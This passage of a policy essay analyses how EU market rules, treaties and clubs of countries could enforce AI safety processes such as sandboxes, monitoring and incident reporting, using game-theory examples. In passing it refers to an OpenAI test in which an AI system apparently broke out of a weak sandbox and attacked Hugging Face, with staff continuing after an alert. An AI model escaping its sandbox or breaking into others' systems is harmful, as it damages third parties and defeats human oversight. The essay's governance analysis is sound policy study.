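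The EU's AI Office depends largely on what developers report. After the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's role from a company blog post. In November, campaigners, researchers and members of the Parliament warned EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

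The AI Office has few people for such work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), although Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator on the day its powers began. The Office does have a channel for whistleblowers, and an employee who has seen a sandbox fail may be more useful than more questionnaires.

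Weak verification also makes fines a weaker deterrent. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. But if it thinks the Commission has only a one in ten chance of discovering a skipped precaution, the expected fine is at most €150 million, so the fine alone would not justify a precaution that costs more. Losing the European market would cost the developer far more than the fine, but officials are less likely to impose that penalty because it would also hurt European users.

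### Separate processes and withheld models

The California effect depends on it being cheaper for a company to make one version of its product for every market than to make two. Whether that holds for AI developers depends on which part of their work a rule affects.

A developer that spends months and a fortune on a pretraining run won't do a second one for Europe, so a European rule about monitoring that run in effect applies worldwide. Weight security is also hard to limit to one market, because a thief who copies the weights from a server in Texas has the same model that Europeans use. If European rules raised the standard for either, people outside Europe would benefit too.

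Developers can separate internal deployment and research from their European business much more easily. A developer could follow the Code carefully for the models it sells and treat its research models differently. It could also release a model in America first and do the full assessment only when it was ready to sell in Europe. Paperwork is the easiest to separate. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic keeps a compliance framework for its legal duties apart from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

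A developer can also stay out of the market. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the draft Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 the licence for Meta's new open-weight models that could interpret images excluded people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use other companies' products that contained the models. The underlying dispute was mainly about privacy law, but a developer could do the same to avoid safety rules. The Commission's guidelines explicitly allow for this. If a developer clearly excludes the European market, a company that builds the model into a product for Europe becomes responsible for the model instead.

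The new responsible party would have duties about a development process it could not change. The company could document and test the model, but it had no part in the training and could not improve the developer's sandboxes or weight security, so its only recourse would be to choose another model.

### Open weights

The Act exempts open-source models from some of its rules, but not if they carry systemic risk. A Chinese developer that lets Europeans download the weights of such a model therefore has the same duties as OpenAI. But the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no offices or assets in Europe. It could order the company to withdraw the model, but that would not erase the copies people had already downloaded.

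A developer also loses little by leaving a market where it gives its product away. In the example, D's threat would put almost no profit at risk. Some Chinese developers also sell online access to their models, and European businesses may hesitate to buy from one that breaks the law. Europe therefore has some influence over them, but much less than it has over OpenAI, which sells subscriptions across the continent.

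Some capable models may not be subject to the strictest duties. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3, the model on which it built R1, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Newer models may well exceed the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it as subject to these duties. But when a developer distills one model from another, the Commission does not count the computing power used to train the original. A company that distilled an American model could therefore match much of its ability while reporting far less computation.

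Europeans also would not always want to keep such models out. If the Commission had ordered Z.ai to withdraw GLM‑5.2, which Hugging Face used to analyse the July attack, defenders in Europe would have lost a useful tool, and Z.ai's laboratory would not have been any more careful.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the world through the size of its market. The effect requires many customers, capable regulators and strict rules. It also requires customers who cannot easily move elsewhere and companies that find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to keep several.

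In August 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted a similar effect for AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change what they offer outside Europe, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, and thought the *de facto* effect was especially likely among large American technology companies whose systems the AI Act would class as high-risk.

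They were writing about an early draft of the Act, three months before ChatGPT appeared. The high-risk rules that they considered most likely to spread will not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet test that part of the forecast. The rules for the most capable models came later in the negotiations. (Anderljung then helped to lead one of the groups that wrote the Code.)

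The record on copying the EU is mixed so far. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024 with extra duties for AI that could seriously affect people's lives or rights. California and New York regulated frontier developers after the EU did, but, as Williams and Freund note, all three drew on the companies' own frameworks. The EU turned some of the industry's existing practices into legal duties, which makes it harder for companies to abandon them. Governments have also moved toward lighter regulation. The EU postponed part of its own law, and two months later, in September 2026, the United States persuaded the G20 to endorse light-touch principles.

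A precaution that a company adopted worldwide only because of the Act would be evidence of a *de facto* effect on safety processes. There is no clear example yet. The EU has had enforcement powers for only four months, and many of the relevant changes would not be visible to outsiders.

### Market access and cooperation

Lancieri and co-authors expect governments that regulate AI to face a choice between fragmentation and arbitrage, in which companies move to places with laxer rules. Europe's approach reduces arbitrage for products, since OpenAI would still need to comply to sell in Berlin even if it moved its headquarters to Dubai. But if India, Brazil and Japan each demanded their own safety framework and tests, developers would spend more time on paperwork without necessarily becoming more careful.

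Lancieri and co-authors think this tension may lead countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules, although the stakes could also push them towards isolation. Withheld models and retaliation would both be signs of isolation. The American government has criticised the Code and threatened tariffs over other European rules that burden its companies. If the cost of retaliation exceeded Europe's share of the harm, even a determined Commission might decide not to enforce its rules strictly.

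Europe's influence is also uneven, as it is greatest over companies that earn a lot there, which are mostly American. An American developer that fears a Chinese rival would get little reassurance from a law that the rival can largely ignore. This unevenness matters most if overall safety depends on the developer that makes the least effort.

Market access rules can therefore replace part of an agreement between governments. They can probably get developers that want European customers to write safety frameworks, report incidents and test models before release, and perhaps to better protect the weights of models on sale. They are unlikely to make developers delay training for long, or handle a model carefully if it never leaves an American or Chinese laboratory. Those precautions matter greatly for preventing loss of control, and they are the ones a developer can most easily skip without being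 noticed.

European leaders act as though they need more than the size of their market to impose safety processes on foreign developers. In November 2026 they renewed their campaign for a global pact on AI, hoping that President Trump's losses in the midterm elections would make one easier to reach. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk, her reason was that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

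## Would a treaty on safety processes hold?

A treaty could cover models that never go on sale, because each government would regulate the developers on its own territory. But no court can make a country keep a treaty it would rather leave. Economists therefore ask whether a treaty is self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such treaties can do little when many countries share a problem. The prospects are much better when only two countries matter.

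### Who would join and who would leave

Suppose treaty members in the three-country example choose the rules that are best for them as a group, while any country outside the treaty chooses the rules that are best for itself. Strict rules still cost a country 10, and each lax developer does 8 of harm to each country.

| Members of the treaty | Each member's result | Each outsider's result | World |
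|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −24 | −72 |
| A and B | −18 | −8 | −44 |
| A, B and C | −10 | – | −30 |

A and B would both keep a treaty between them. If A left, B would lose 10 by following rules that spared it only 8 in harm, so it would go lax too, and both their payoffs would fall from −18 to −24. A can believe this threat because going lax would be in B's own interest.

C would stay out, because it gets −8 as an outsider and −10 as a member. A and B could threaten to abandon their treaty unless C joined, but carrying out the threat would leave each of them 6 worse off, so C has no reason to believe them. C gains 16 from the treaty without signing it, while A and B, which bear its burden, gain 6 each.

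If strict rules cost 20, all three countries would join. If one left, the other two would abandon the treaty, because each member's rules would cost it 20 and spare the pair only 16. The country that left would then end at −24 instead of −20. But each country now gains only 4 from full cooperation, whereas it would gain 14 if the rules cost 10. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved a general version of this result. A treaty can hold some 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperation are small. The largest workable number depends on the problem, and for some problems even three countries are too many.

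Governments can also choose how strict to be. In an example of Barrett's, described in a paper from the FAO, the United Nations' food agency, ten identical countries clean up shared pollution. Each unit of cleanup is worth 10 to every country, and the cost to the country doing it rises with the square of the amount. A country acting alone cleans up 40 units. Treaty members count the benefits to each other, so two members clean up 80 units each and three clean up 120 each.

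| Members | Each member's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or not, so it may as well join. A fourth would drop from 6,200 to 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. If there were only two countries in the world, both would sign.

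Many treaties take effect only when a minimum number of countries have joined. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explain why countries accept such a clause even though each has an incentive to free-ride. In the three-country example, if the clause required all three signatures, C would get −10 by signing and −24 by refusing, so it would sign. The clause is less useful once the treaty is in force, because C could then leave and A and B would still prefer to stay strict, if necessary by signing a new treaty between themselves.

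### Is AI easier than climate change?

Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so suppose that only countries A and B have a frontier developer. If both sign a treaty, each gets −10. If either leaves, the other becomes lax too and each gets −16, so both stay. C has no developer to regulate, and the treaty between A and B improves its result from −16 to 0 whether or not it signs.

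This treaty holds if strict rules cost between 8 and 16. Below 8, each country would adopt them alone. Above 16, A and B would rather both be lax, even though the rules could still be worth their cost to the world. C could then pay for them. If the rules cost 20 and C gave A and B 5 each, A and B would end at −15 and C at −10, which is better for all three than −16. (If C stood for a hundred small countries, each would be tempted to leave the payment to the others.)

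On these numbers, a treaty on AI is easier than one on climate change because so few countries need to agree. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* makes a similar argument from the history of trade policy. American tariffs and export controls came too late to constrain an economy that already had deep commercial ties, but AI still has few enough important actors that a rule written today might hold.

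New entrants would weaken the treaty. If a company in C became a frontier developer, C would stay outside, and A and B would each get −18 instead of −10. They would still keep the treaty, because without it they would each get −24. If each lax entrant also took 3 of profit from each strict developer, A and B would each get −21 with one entrant, which is still better than −24. With three entrants, they would each get −43 if they stayed strict and −40 if they abandoned the treaty, so it would collapse.

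*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States and China stopped development, developers elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. It also cites research showing that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years, which many more countries could afford.

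### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the danger that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until the danger is under control, possibly for decades.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold above which the EU presumes a model carries systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Because better methods would gradually make any limit on computation ineffective, the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence.

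To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to these sites. Officials would also interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer whistleblowers asylum.

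A member that suspected a secret site could ask for an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Scher and colleagues took this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members never requested such an inspection in its first 25 years. Another weakness is that their draft requires the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so as worded it would let either country block an inspection of its own site.

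Under the draft treaty, a member can leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula that several nuclear treaties use. During the notice period, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If a country tries to build superintelligence anyway, the draft allows other members to respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

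A superpower that decided to leave would probably keep its chips, and other members might well decide not to bomb a nuclear-armed country. The exit terms are therefore more credible for small countries than for the two whose membership matters most. For those two, the main deterrent would be that the other would start building again too. The draft leaves data centres standing so that people can keep using existing models, which would also let a country restart quickly.

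A halt would also be a much bigger sacrifice than better sandboxes and monitoring. The two governments would accept it only if they thought the danger was enormous. Scher and colleagues think it is, but they acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and other measures to build confidence.

### A limit that expires

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such a treaty should end. Finke found that earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate change, don't set specific conditions for ending. They deal mainly with countries that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. An AI treaty needs to cover both early withdrawal and the conditions for ending, because a limit on training also holds back useful models.

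Finke assumes that NATO's members and China would accept a five-year limit on the computation used to train a model. During those five years, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. If the treaty's members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, companies confident that the treaty would lapse could spend its last years preparing to race.

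Finke's proposed treaty would let a member leave after extraordinary events on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members should have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up. If no outsider could reach the frontier, Finke would leave the clause out. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave a treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles.

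A notice period also protects members from each other. If A announces that it will go lax in four months, B can plan to do the same on the same day, so A never gets the −8 it would have had while B was still strict. A would then gain nothing by leaving unless it could expand its training much faster than B.

Finke leaves the methods for checking the limit to other researchers and assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips. The main reason to comply would then be reputation, which is a weak incentive. Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

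Finke's conditions for raising the limit could bring safety processes into the treaty. For example, members might allow larger training runs only after developers had shown that a capable model could withstand determined attempts to misuse it. But the conditions that best measure the danger are harder to check. Finke rates progress in safety as an accurate guide to when a limit can be relaxed but only moderately verifiable, and a fixed date as easy to verify but a poor guide to danger.

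### Is restraint rational for both powers?

The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly address safety processes more directly. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* proposes constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, with verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right about the incentives, the terms for withdrawal matter less than in the other two proposals, because neither country would want to withdraw.

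The two-country example supports only part of the argument. Both countries are better off if both are strict (−10 each) than if both are lax (−16 each). But A would do better still, at −8, if it went lax and B stayed strict. Staying strict is A's best choice only if B would otherwise stop cooperating in response, which depends on whether B would find out that A had gone lax.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. Each side would still need to be confident that the other is under the same constraint, which is easier to achieve for a limit on chips than for most safety processes.

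### Why safety processes are harder to check than chips

Barrett concluded in 1998 that the main limit on international cooperation is deterring free riders, and that enforcing compliance is a lesser problem. For AI, enforcing compliance could be the bigger problem. In a treaty between two countries, neither gains by leaving openly, but each may gain by secretly breaking the rules.

Suppose B abandons the treaty if it catches A cheating. A gets −8 if it cheats undetected and −16 if it is caught, compared with −10 for staying honest. A therefore stays honest if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 25 per cent. If undetected cheating also gave A a lead worth 5, the chance would need to be above 54 per cent.

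Chips are fairly easy to inspect. Scher and colleagues point out that they are expensive and specialised, few companies make them, and a frontier developer needs thousands. Data centres also use a lot of power, which helps intelligence agencies find them. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

Inspectors have much less to count when they check sandboxes and monitoring. An inspector who visited OpenAI in June 2026 could have seen software monitoring its large training runs without learning that the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in lacked this safeguard. Engineers can also change a sandbox's internet access in minutes and change it back before the next visit. Some failures come from staff decisions, as when OpenAI's staff chose to continue a test after an alert.

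Commercial and military secrets make inspection harder still, because checking safety processes exposes far more of them than counting chips does. To judge whether a sandbox is strong enough, an inspector needs to know what the model inside it can do, and that model may be the company's next product. Testing how well a company guards its weights could show a rival government how to steal them.

Arms control treaties have also been difficult to verify. Under the START treaty of 1991, American and Soviet negotiators could agree on inspections because missiles and launchers are large and countable. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, as Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. A laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons, and it is also hard to tell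 from outside whether an AI company is monitoring its tests.

Some processes are easier to check than others. If inspectors were already monitoring chips, they could confirm that a company had delayed a large training run. Auditors could compare a company's list of tests with records of its chip use and look for tests that ran without monitoring. Engineers from a country with no frontier developer could do this work and report only whether the company had complied, which would reduce the risk of espionage.

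Employees are probably the best source of information about alerts that a company ignored and tests that it never declared. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them. But an engineer in Beijing who reported a violation to foreigners would take a much greater risk than one in San Francisco. China might therefore learn more about American developers than the United States would about Chinese ones.

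Inspections don't have to be very reliable to deter cheating. If each had an independent one in ten chance of finding a violation, three a year would give a 27 per cent chance of catching A, just enough to deter it in the simpler case. If cheating also brought a lead worth 5, deterrence would take eight inspections a year. Designing safety-process inspections with even a one in ten chance of finding a violation is harder, because the inspector, unlike the host, doesn't know the laboratory.

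Mistakes could end a treaty too. If B wrongly concludes that A has cheated and goes lax, both end up at −16. Scher and colleagues would give an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself before the executive council took up the dispute.

### Would a treaty give away America's lead?

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would end the American lead in AI. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a contest over powerful military technology is, because cooperation would help both powers get the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. This argument is less persuasive to a country that is well ahead. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. The United States could lose a lead of that size, but it is long enough that some officials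 will want to keep it.

A treaty's effect on the US lead over China depends on what it limits. If it caps the size of training runs, the country behind can catch up until both reach the cap. If it makes every developer wait 60 days before using a new model in its research, both countries slow down and the gap stays roughly the same. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual one. The waiting period would reassure the United States by preserving its lead, and China could reject it for that reason.

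Rules on sandboxes, monitoring and incident reports avoid part of this dispute because they would slow developers less and would not cap AI capabilities. They could be a better starting point than a limit on training, even though they are harder to check.

### Would a treaty concentrate power?

To enforce a treaty, governments would need powers to track researchers, monitor training and control large data centres, and officials could misuse those powers to silence critics or favour particular companies. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because one to ten people with little public oversight might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and controls shared between several countries.

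That reply is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but it doesn't justify the same powers for a treaty on ordinary safety processes. Such a treaty could leave data centres in private hands and give inspectors access only to the records they need.

Smaller countries have a further reason to object. In the draft, the United States and China can amend the treaty between themselves, while other members can only recommend changes. This makes the treaty quicker to adapt and may reflect who has influence over AI. But countries that would suffer from an accident would have to accept rules they cannot change, and some might prefer not to join.

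### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have not negotiated anything close to these proposals. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their officials restarted a dialogue on AI risks, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks one goal should be safety agreements that limit China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The Brookings article disagrees with that approach.

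Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from the two governments of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Another exchange in the dialogue is due by November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

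The incident channel could be valuable even without a treaty. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company, American officials could use the channel to explain where the agent came from before the Chinese government mistook the break-in for a state attack. But the channel could help enforce rules on safety processes only if each country had to report failures that the other had not noticed.

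Within a week of the announcements, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved.

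Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" but did not list them.

The clearest result concerned armed forces. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should be involved before any major military operation (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Both countries give up little by agreeing, since few generals want software to start a war without their involvement,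 and the agreement would not affect how OpenAI or Z.ai tests a model.

In the two-country example, a government that turns down a treaty gives up 6, but Trump's refusal could make sense to officials who think the danger is small, expect China to cheat or hope to win the race. Bessent's remarks suggest that rivalry is at least part of the reason for the refusal. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Xi's support for human control is not good evidence that China would accept inspections. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

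### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office listed its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

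A treaty on safety processes would most need disclosure and independent checks. British officials have relevant experience, since the UK AI Security Institute already tests American companies' models. But most G20 members have no frontier developer and could sign without burdening a company of their own, as C could in the two-country case. Their signatures would change little at frontier developers unless the United States and China also signed.

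Barrett's results suggest that, with so many governments involved, an agreement will either have few members or require little of them. An undemanding agreement could still be a useful start. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to study the damage to the ozone layer without requiring them to cut any emissions, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for countries to follow that order, and proposes that they accept a limit first and work out the conditions for relaxing it while it is in force.

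## Could a club of countries make strict rules pay?

A treaty on safety processes protects outsiders as well as members, so outsiders have little reason to sign it. Members can often leave freely, too. Pomerleau (2020) notes in *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* that the United States could abandon the Paris Agreement on climate change without any contractual consequences. A club is a group of countries that reserves certain benefits for members who meet its rules, so that countries lose out by staying outside.

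### How exclusion changes the incentive

In the three-country example, C gains 2 by staying lax while A and B are strict, because it ends at −8 instead of −10. Suppose A and B each sell something that C values at 1.5, and both stop selling to lax countries. C would then end at −11 outside the club, so it joins. A and B only have to take away slightly more than the 2 C gains by being lax, not the full 16 of harm it does them.

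More expensive rules need a larger penalty. C bears 8 of the harm from its own developer, so a penalty of 3 makes it accept rules that cost up to 11. A penalty of 16, equal to the harm C does to A and B, would make it accept every rule that is worth its cost to the world. With a still larger penalty, the club could impose rules that cost the world more than they save. National champions also increase the penalty needed. When lax developers take profit from strict rivals, as in the earlier example, C gains 8 by staying lax, so a penalty of 3 is too small to make it adopt the rules.

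The club also needs enough members. If only A were strict, B would gain 2 and lose 1.5 by staying lax, so it would stay out. A and B have to start together, and they have reason to, since a treaty between them leaves each 6 better off than no treaty.

The threat to exclude C may not be credible, though. If A and B each earn 1 by selling to C, they each lose that 1 by excluding it. Once C has decided to stay lax, they would do better to sell to it anyway, so C may expect them to give in.

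### Nordhaus's climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus avoids this difficulty by choosing a penalty that benefits the countries imposing it. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff can make a country richer at its trading partners' expense, partly because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep customers. Members would therefore want to impose the tariff even if it changed nobody's climate policy.

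The tariff covers all goods because a tariff on the goods' carbon content alone would miss most emissions. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a tariff on carbon content would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. Similarly, a penalty on the AI models a country sells would miss careless tests of models it never sells.

Nordhaus tested the club in a model of 15 regions, each of which joins only if its own welfare improves. He ran 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs of 0 to 10 per cent. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a tonne, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

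| Tariff on non-members | US outside the club | US inside the club | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would rather benefit from other countries' cuts than make its own. With a tariff, it loses $15.6 billion in trade by staying out of the club. It gains $36.7 billion by joining, because it can then tax imports from the countries still outside.

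No region joined the club when it had no tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent were enough for full participation. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every region in. At medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average world carbon price than the $50 target, because so many countries chose to pay the tariff instead of joining. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target, while the tariff's cost to an outsider stays the same.

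An AI club would probably face the same limit. It might persuade countries to require monitoring and incident reports but fail if it also asked them to delay training for months.

The model assumes that nobody retaliates. If outsiders imposed tariffs of their own, members could lose much of what they gain from trade. In the worked example, the United States would still be $7.4 billion better off inside the club if retaliation wiped out the whole $36.7 billion, but a wider trade war could make membership a loss. Nordhaus acknowledges that the danger to the trading system is serious and says governments should accept it only if the climate benefits are clear.

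Existing trade treaties are another obstacle, because they restrict tariffs like this one, which punish countries for how they produce goods. Nordhaus proposes amending those treaties to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, and warns against using the same approach for every worthy cause. Supporters of an AI club would have to convince governments that AI accidents are as grave a threat as climate change.

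The club could also be unfair to poorer countries. South Africa joined in only 45 per cent of the versions with a tariff, compared with 83 per cent for the European Union, because its economy depends heavily on carbon and it would have to choose between expensive emissions cuts and expensive penalties. Nordhaus would exempt low-income countries until they became richer. In AI, strict rules would cost most poor countries very little because they have no frontier developer. The greater risk for them would be losing access to chips and models if they couldn't afford the regulators that membership required.

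The model also assumes that each extra tonne of carbon does the same damage, which fits AI less well. Nordhaus notes that if there were a catastrophic threshold, many combinations of countries could keep the world safe, and a club might then survive one country leaving but not several members and non-members changing places.

### What could an AI club withhold?

Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club include being able to exclude outsiders at little cost to members. An AI club can't exclude outsiders from the benefit of a lower risk of disaster, so it has to withhold something else from them.

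One option is for the club to set conditions that foreign developers must meet to sell to its customers. Large markets can already do this alone, as the European Union does, but a club would let smaller countries combine their markets. Suppose strict rules cost a developer 10 and it earns 4 in each of three countries. No single country could make it comply, because it would lose only 4 by leaving, but the three together could, because it would lose 12. This would not influence a developer that gives its models away.

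Advanced chips are harder to replace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes selling the best chips only to countries whose AI regulation meets an international standard. The key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and many production steps depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country can't escape the threat by stockpiling them. But a company that can't buy chips can rent them from a cloud provider in another country, so a club that withheld chips would have to restrict cloud computing too.

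Members could also withhold their best models. A cloud provider can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas chips keep working after deliveries stop. But the countries whose rules matter most, those with their own frontier developers, need foreign models least, so withholding models would give members more influence over Portugal than over China.

Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, all of these penalties cost the seller money. Nvidia loses revenue when it can't sell chips, and OpenAI when it can't sell subscriptions. An AI club would need some other way to stop its members from selling to outsiders.

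### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggested one. Their plan borrows from aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if its government falls short of international safety standards. It would work like this:

1. Countries with advanced AI set up regulators, help other countries to do the same, and agree with them on minimum standards.
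2. A new International AI Organization checks each government's laws and whether it can reliably enforce them. It certifies countries, leaving each government to inspect its own companies.
3. Participating countries refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country.
4. They can also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to such countries.
5. After a period of notice, the organisation can make both trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that keeps trading with outsiders loses its own certificate.

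The last step addresses the temptation to keep selling. In the three-country example, A earns 1 by selling to a lax C. If selling to C made A an outsider, A would lose access to what B sells, which is worth 1.5, so A enforces the ban. Punishing an outsider usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Under this rule, enforcement happens unless a government works to avoid it.

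The protection is fragile when a club has few members. If A leaves a club of two, nobody remains to punish B for trading with A. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets, or even one, could set off a series of exits.

The standards could cover safety processes directly. Trager and colleagues sketch a version in which a developer would need a licence to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ operations. The developer would describe the project to its regulator beforehand and would have to show that its systems were secure. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and could not serve unlicensed developers.

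Leaving inspections to home governments protects commercial and military secrets, which makes the plan more acceptable to the countries with the most advanced companies. But it also relies on governments that may be lenient with those companies, as American states were with water pollution that flowed to their neighbours. The organisation would therefore need to judge the results of each country's laws as well as the laws themselves.

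The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, already assesses countries this way and lists those that fall short. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Trager and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell how much this reduced money laundering, because criminals try to hide it. Careless testing would be hard to measure for the same reason.

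The ban on imports is the hardest part to enforce. A German carmaker might use a model from an uncertified country to write a car's software, and customs officials could not tell this by inspecting the car. They would need a reliable record of which models each supplier had used. A ban limited to AI services would be easier to enforce, but losing that smaller market would hurt a country outside the club less.

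Trager and colleagues think their restrictions are compatible with trade law, which lets governments protect life, health and essential security. These exceptions usually concern the final product, but they argue that the exceptions can also cover how a company made it. They are more optimistic than Nordhaus, although his tariff would hit every import from an outsider, including goods that have nothing to do with carbon. A penalty tied more closely to the danger is easier to defend in court but puts less pressure on outsiders.

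The plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could move its riskiest work into a military project. Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer and to need different rules. They also suggest that a small group of countries could start. The group could act faster, and its members would share secrets more readily, but excluded countries would be less likely to regard its standards as legitimate. The organisation could help smaller countries qualify by inspecting companies for governments that couldn't afford to do so.

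### Sharing technology in return for restraint

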